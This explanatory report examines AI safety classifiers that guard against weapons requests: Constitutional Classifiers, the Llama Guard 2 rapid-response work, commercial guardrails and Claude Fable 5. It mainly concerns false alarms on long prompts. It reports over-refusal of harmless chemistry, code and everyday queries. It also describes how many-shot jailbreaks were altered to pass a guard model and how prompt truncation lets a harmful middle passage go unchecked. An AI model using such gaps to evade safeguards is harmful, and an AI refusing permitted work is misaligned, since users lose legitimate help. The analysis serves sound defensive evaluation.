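Anthropic has published how often two generations of its classifiers, trained to detect requests about weapons, stopped real users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer system flagged 0.05% of queries on live traffic. Neither generation has a published rate for long prompts, and someone who pastes in hundreds of examples may be far more likely to get a refusal than the average user.

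### Retraining a guard model on a few attacks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) accepted that attackers would keep finding new jailbreaks, and tested how well a developer could block each kind after seeing a few examples. They collected successful examples of six kinds of attack, then had a language model write about 1,000 variants of each that applied the same strategy to other harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts, and set its threshold so that it refused the same share of harmless training prompts as before fine-tuning.

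Many-shot jailbreaking was one of the six kinds. Its plain form never succeeded, because Llama Guard 2 caught it before any retraining. Peng and colleagues had to alter the prompts to get them past the guard model, and even the altered version failed on GPT-4o, one of the three models that Llama Guard 2 protected.

After the researchers had seen one example of each attack, retraining cut attack success by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on modified versions. These figures are averages over all six kinds of attack and all three models. The paper shows the many-shot results only as curves in a chart, and the modified many-shot attack differed only in using more shots. The variants contributed much of the improvement. The retrained guard model let through about 12% of attacks without them and 1.3% with the full set.

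Peng and colleagues report that refusals of ordinary chats rose only minimally, but they again give the rates only in a chart. They measured refusals on WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, which also supplied the harmless training prompts. They acknowledge that the guard model may have done well partly because it had adapted to WildChat. The guard model could also have learned to treat repeated exchanges as a sign of attack, since few ordinary chats contain dozens of worked examples.

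Llama Guard 2 can read only 8,192 tokens, so the researchers cut the middle out of longer prompts. For a 70,000-token prompt, that removes about 88% of the text. A many-shot jailbreak still has harmful examples at both ends after the cut, but a single harmful passage in the middle would be removed before Llama Guard 2 could check it.

### From written rules to training data

Anthropic's best-known defence of 2024 added a warning to the prompt, but its next system blocked text outright. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe training that system's classifiers from a "constitution", a plain-language list of harmful and harmless topics. In their chemical weapons example, the harmful topics include obtaining restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include school chemistry and how soap is made.

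A language model without safety training wrote requests on each topic and answered them. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. The researchers then created more examples by translating and rewording the existing ones and putting them into known jailbreak formats. They also added harmless text from outside contractors. When they find a new danger, they can add a rule and generate new examples without collecting real attacks first.

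The harmless topics fall into three groups: harmless chemistry, dangerous subjects other than chemistry, and everyday subjects such as gardening. Leaving out any one group made the classifiers worse. Although this data was meant to reduce false alarms, including all three groups also improved detection by over 40%, because the researchers set the threshold by the scores of harmless text. In the earlier example with normal curves, a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts caught 75% of attacks. If better training lowers the scores of harmless prompts by half a standard deviation, the operator can lower the threshold by the same amount, and recall rises to 88% with no extra false alarms.

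However, harmless examples can make the labels unreliable if they are too close to the harmful ones. This happened when Sharma and colleagues used a language model to invent new attacks and supposedly harmless counterparts, because some of the counterparts were too close to forbidden topics. The researchers left this data out of their later version. They had more success when they found topics that a classifier blocked too often, added those topics to the harmless list and retrained the classifier.

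### What each classifier reads

The first generation had two classifiers. The input classifier read the whole prompt and was instructed to report whether any turn contained or requested forbidden information, so one harmful turn was enough to flag the prompt, as in chunked detection. The output classifier read only the model's answer and updated its score after every token. If the score passed the threshold, the service stopped the answer.

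Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt alone, then keeps checking the prompt and answer together as the model writes. They made this change because some answers looked harmless when read without the prompt.

The designs differ in how they handle the forum operator who pastes in 200 posts for moderation. Suppose some of the posts describe how to make a chemical weapon, and the model correctly answers "remove".

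| Classifier | Text it checks | Likely effect on the forum operator |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt | Blocks the prompt because of the posts |
| Output | Answer | Lets the answer through |
| Exchange | Prompt, then prompt and answer together | May block the prompt before the model answers |

The output classifier works well here because a suspicious-looking prompt can have a harmless answer. It can still catch a successful many-shot jailbreak because the answer contains the harmful instructions. Sharma and colleagues list many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks their output classifier mitigates but give no separate success rate for it.

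In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, prompts averaged 19,323 tokens and answers averaged 607. The output classifier therefore checks about 3% as much text as the input classifier, which leaves less harmless text to dilute a harmful passage or set off a false alarm by chance. It can stop an answer too late, but in a test on about 10,000 answers to attacks, harmful information appeared before the stop in only 1.17% of cases.

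Harmless users lose much of this benefit if a service's input classifier can block on its own. Anthropic kept a check on the prompt because attackers can ask for answers in disguised form. An operator can still choose how much each classifier blocks by setting its threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks without exceeding set limits on false alarms. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer WildChat conversations. An operator could add a similar limit for prompts with hundreds of harmless examples, which would probably raise the input threshold and leave more of the blocking to the output classifier.

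### What the first generation cost users

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its test questions about weapons. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 estimated hours of trying, and many-shot jailbreaking was not among the strategies that worked on individual questions. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy.

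Sharma and colleagues then built a version for chemical weapons, with more harmless topics, smaller classifiers and new thresholds. They tested it on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training data. The success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to under 5% with them. The classifiers increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

The trained classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 more refusals, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. The sample came from free and paying users, and Anthropic didn't select conversations by how harmful they looked.

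Here too, one group of users, those asking about chemistry, fared worse than average. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, nine times the increase on general traffic. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, which has much harder questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same level of detection, which suggests that some of the errors came from a poor understanding of chemistry.

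### The second generation

The newest system works in two stages. A probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, checks the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

As an example with invented values, suppose the probe gives a harmless query a score of 3, the classifier gives it −4, and the system blocks anything above zero. The final score is 1.65 − 1.8 = −0.15, so the user gets an answer. On live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all queries. More than 99% of the queries sent to the second stage therefore went through.

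Cunningham and colleagues also trained the probe to avoid isolated peaks. They average its scores over 16 neighbouring tokens and give each position t this weight in training:

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_j / τ)

Here z_t is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If one position in a harmless text scores 4, the other 99 score −2, and τ is 1, the high score gets 80% of the weight. Training therefore concentrates on the false alarm that would have interrupted the user.

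The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got a system to answer more than five of eight questions about weapons in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Relative cost | Live refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
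| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then both scores combined | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in compute. The paper's headline result is that the new system uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. It also uses nearly 29 times less than the version with input and output classifiers. If that version added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, as in the 2025 test, the new one would add a little under 1%.

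Refusals fell by less than the paper's main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their figure of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which would be a reduction of almost 90%. But the older figure counts added refusals per conversation, for different rules, while the newer one counts flagged queries. Their rebuilt version of the old design refused 0.073% of live queries, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. The two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one.

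The gain in detection is also uncertain. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns.

When attacks are rare, most flags are false even if the system flags only 0.05% of prompts. In the earlier example of 100 attacks among 1,000,000 prompts, it would flag about 500 prompts. Even if it caught every attack, about 400 of those flags would be false.

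These results provide little evidence about full-length many-shot prompts. Cunningham and colleagues tested on about 7,000 stored jailbreak exchanges but cut the text at 20,000 tokens, less than a third of the length of the longest attacks from 2024. In live use, their probe smooths its scores with an exponential moving average. One of Google's probes used the same rule and flagged 13.5% of harmless long prompts. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a false alarm from the probe only triggers the second check, but the probe's score still has more than half the weight in the final score.

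### Code reviews on commercial platforms

Other companies' guardrails can behave very differently. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms in early 2025. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that built-in filters are inadequate.

The researchers used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 known jailbreaks, ran the same language model on every platform and set each filter to its strictest level. The table shows what the input filters blocked.

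| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked | Code reviews among them | Jailbreaks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 1 | 65 (53%) |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 6 | 112 (91%) |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 25 | 114 (93%) |

Code reviews caused every false alarm on the first two platforms. On the third, 95 of the 131 blocked prompts were mathematics questions. Unit 42 suggests that the filters misclassified code as an attack because of its keywords or formats. Its published example is a harmless Python script, many lines long, for plotting data. A whole codebase contains far more such text, so it would probably be more likely to cause a false alarm, but Unit 42 didn't test one.

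The third platform blocked two more jailbreaks than the second, but also 125 more harmless prompts. Few operators would accept that tradeoff, though it may be less extreme at the default settings than at the strictest ones. The article doesn't give the number of code reviews among the 1,000 prompts, so the false positive rate for code alone is unknown.

The output filters wrongly blocked only two harmless answers across all three platforms, while the input filters wrongly blocked 138 harmless prompts. This only weakly supports checking answers, since the output filters also blocked just three answers to jailbreaks, in large part because the model itself often refused. A many-shot attack that gets the model to comply would be a harder test.

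### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately accepted more false alarms. According to *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that a request must look very clearly safe to pass. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

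Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the safeguards, though it worked normally within days. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered them with standard cancer terminology. These are individual complaints about a few words or phrases, so they can't show how often the classifiers block harmless long prompts.

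The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes one overall figure from Anthropic, that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic did not immediately respond when asked how often the model refuses requests, so The Register notes that the actual false positive rate could be higher or lower. The 5% figure is also hard to compare with the earlier system's 0.05%, because it counts sessions rather than queries and because Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects, including cyberattacks. If every session had ten queries, each with an equal and independent risk of triggering the safeguards, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of queries, ten times the earlier rate.

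A flag on Fable 5 usually does less harm than a refusal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the service sends the flagged request to Opus 5, a model with weaker abilities in biology. Opus 5 still answers a question about protein but gives less help to someone working on a weapon. According to Anthropic's help page, the user can see the switch.

For one subject, building advanced AI models, the company had planned to give worse answers without telling users. After protests, it made the safeguard visible. It told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

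After each answer, Anthropic's service also prompts Claude to assess whether the conversation was harmful, and stores the result for later review without interrupting the user. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, on Fable 5 this check finds 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the most serious ones, with a reported false positive rate of 1%. The 78% doesn't account for conversations that both methods miss. A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking, but a false alarm here mainly adds to review time.

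### What an average can hide about long prompts

The published refusal rates for both generations of Constitutional Classifiers are not broken down by prompt length. *Rapid Response* and Unit 42 don't break down their results by length either, and Anthropic's 5% figure for Fable 5 covers sessions of every kind. The average prompt on Claude.ai was 19,323 tokens, which suggests that the live measurements included many long inputs, but a few very long prompts could account for much of that average.

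An overall rate does set a limit on the rate for long prompts. If a share s of harmless queries are long, and the classifier refuses a share f of all harmless queries, then

refusal rate for long prompts ≤ f / s

The refusal rate on long prompts reaches this limit when every refusal falls on a long prompt. With f at 0.05% and s at 1%, the classifier could refuse up to 5% of long prompts. If only one query in 1,000 is long, the limit rises to 50%.

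An operator with access to the logs can settle the matter by counting refusals separately in each length band.
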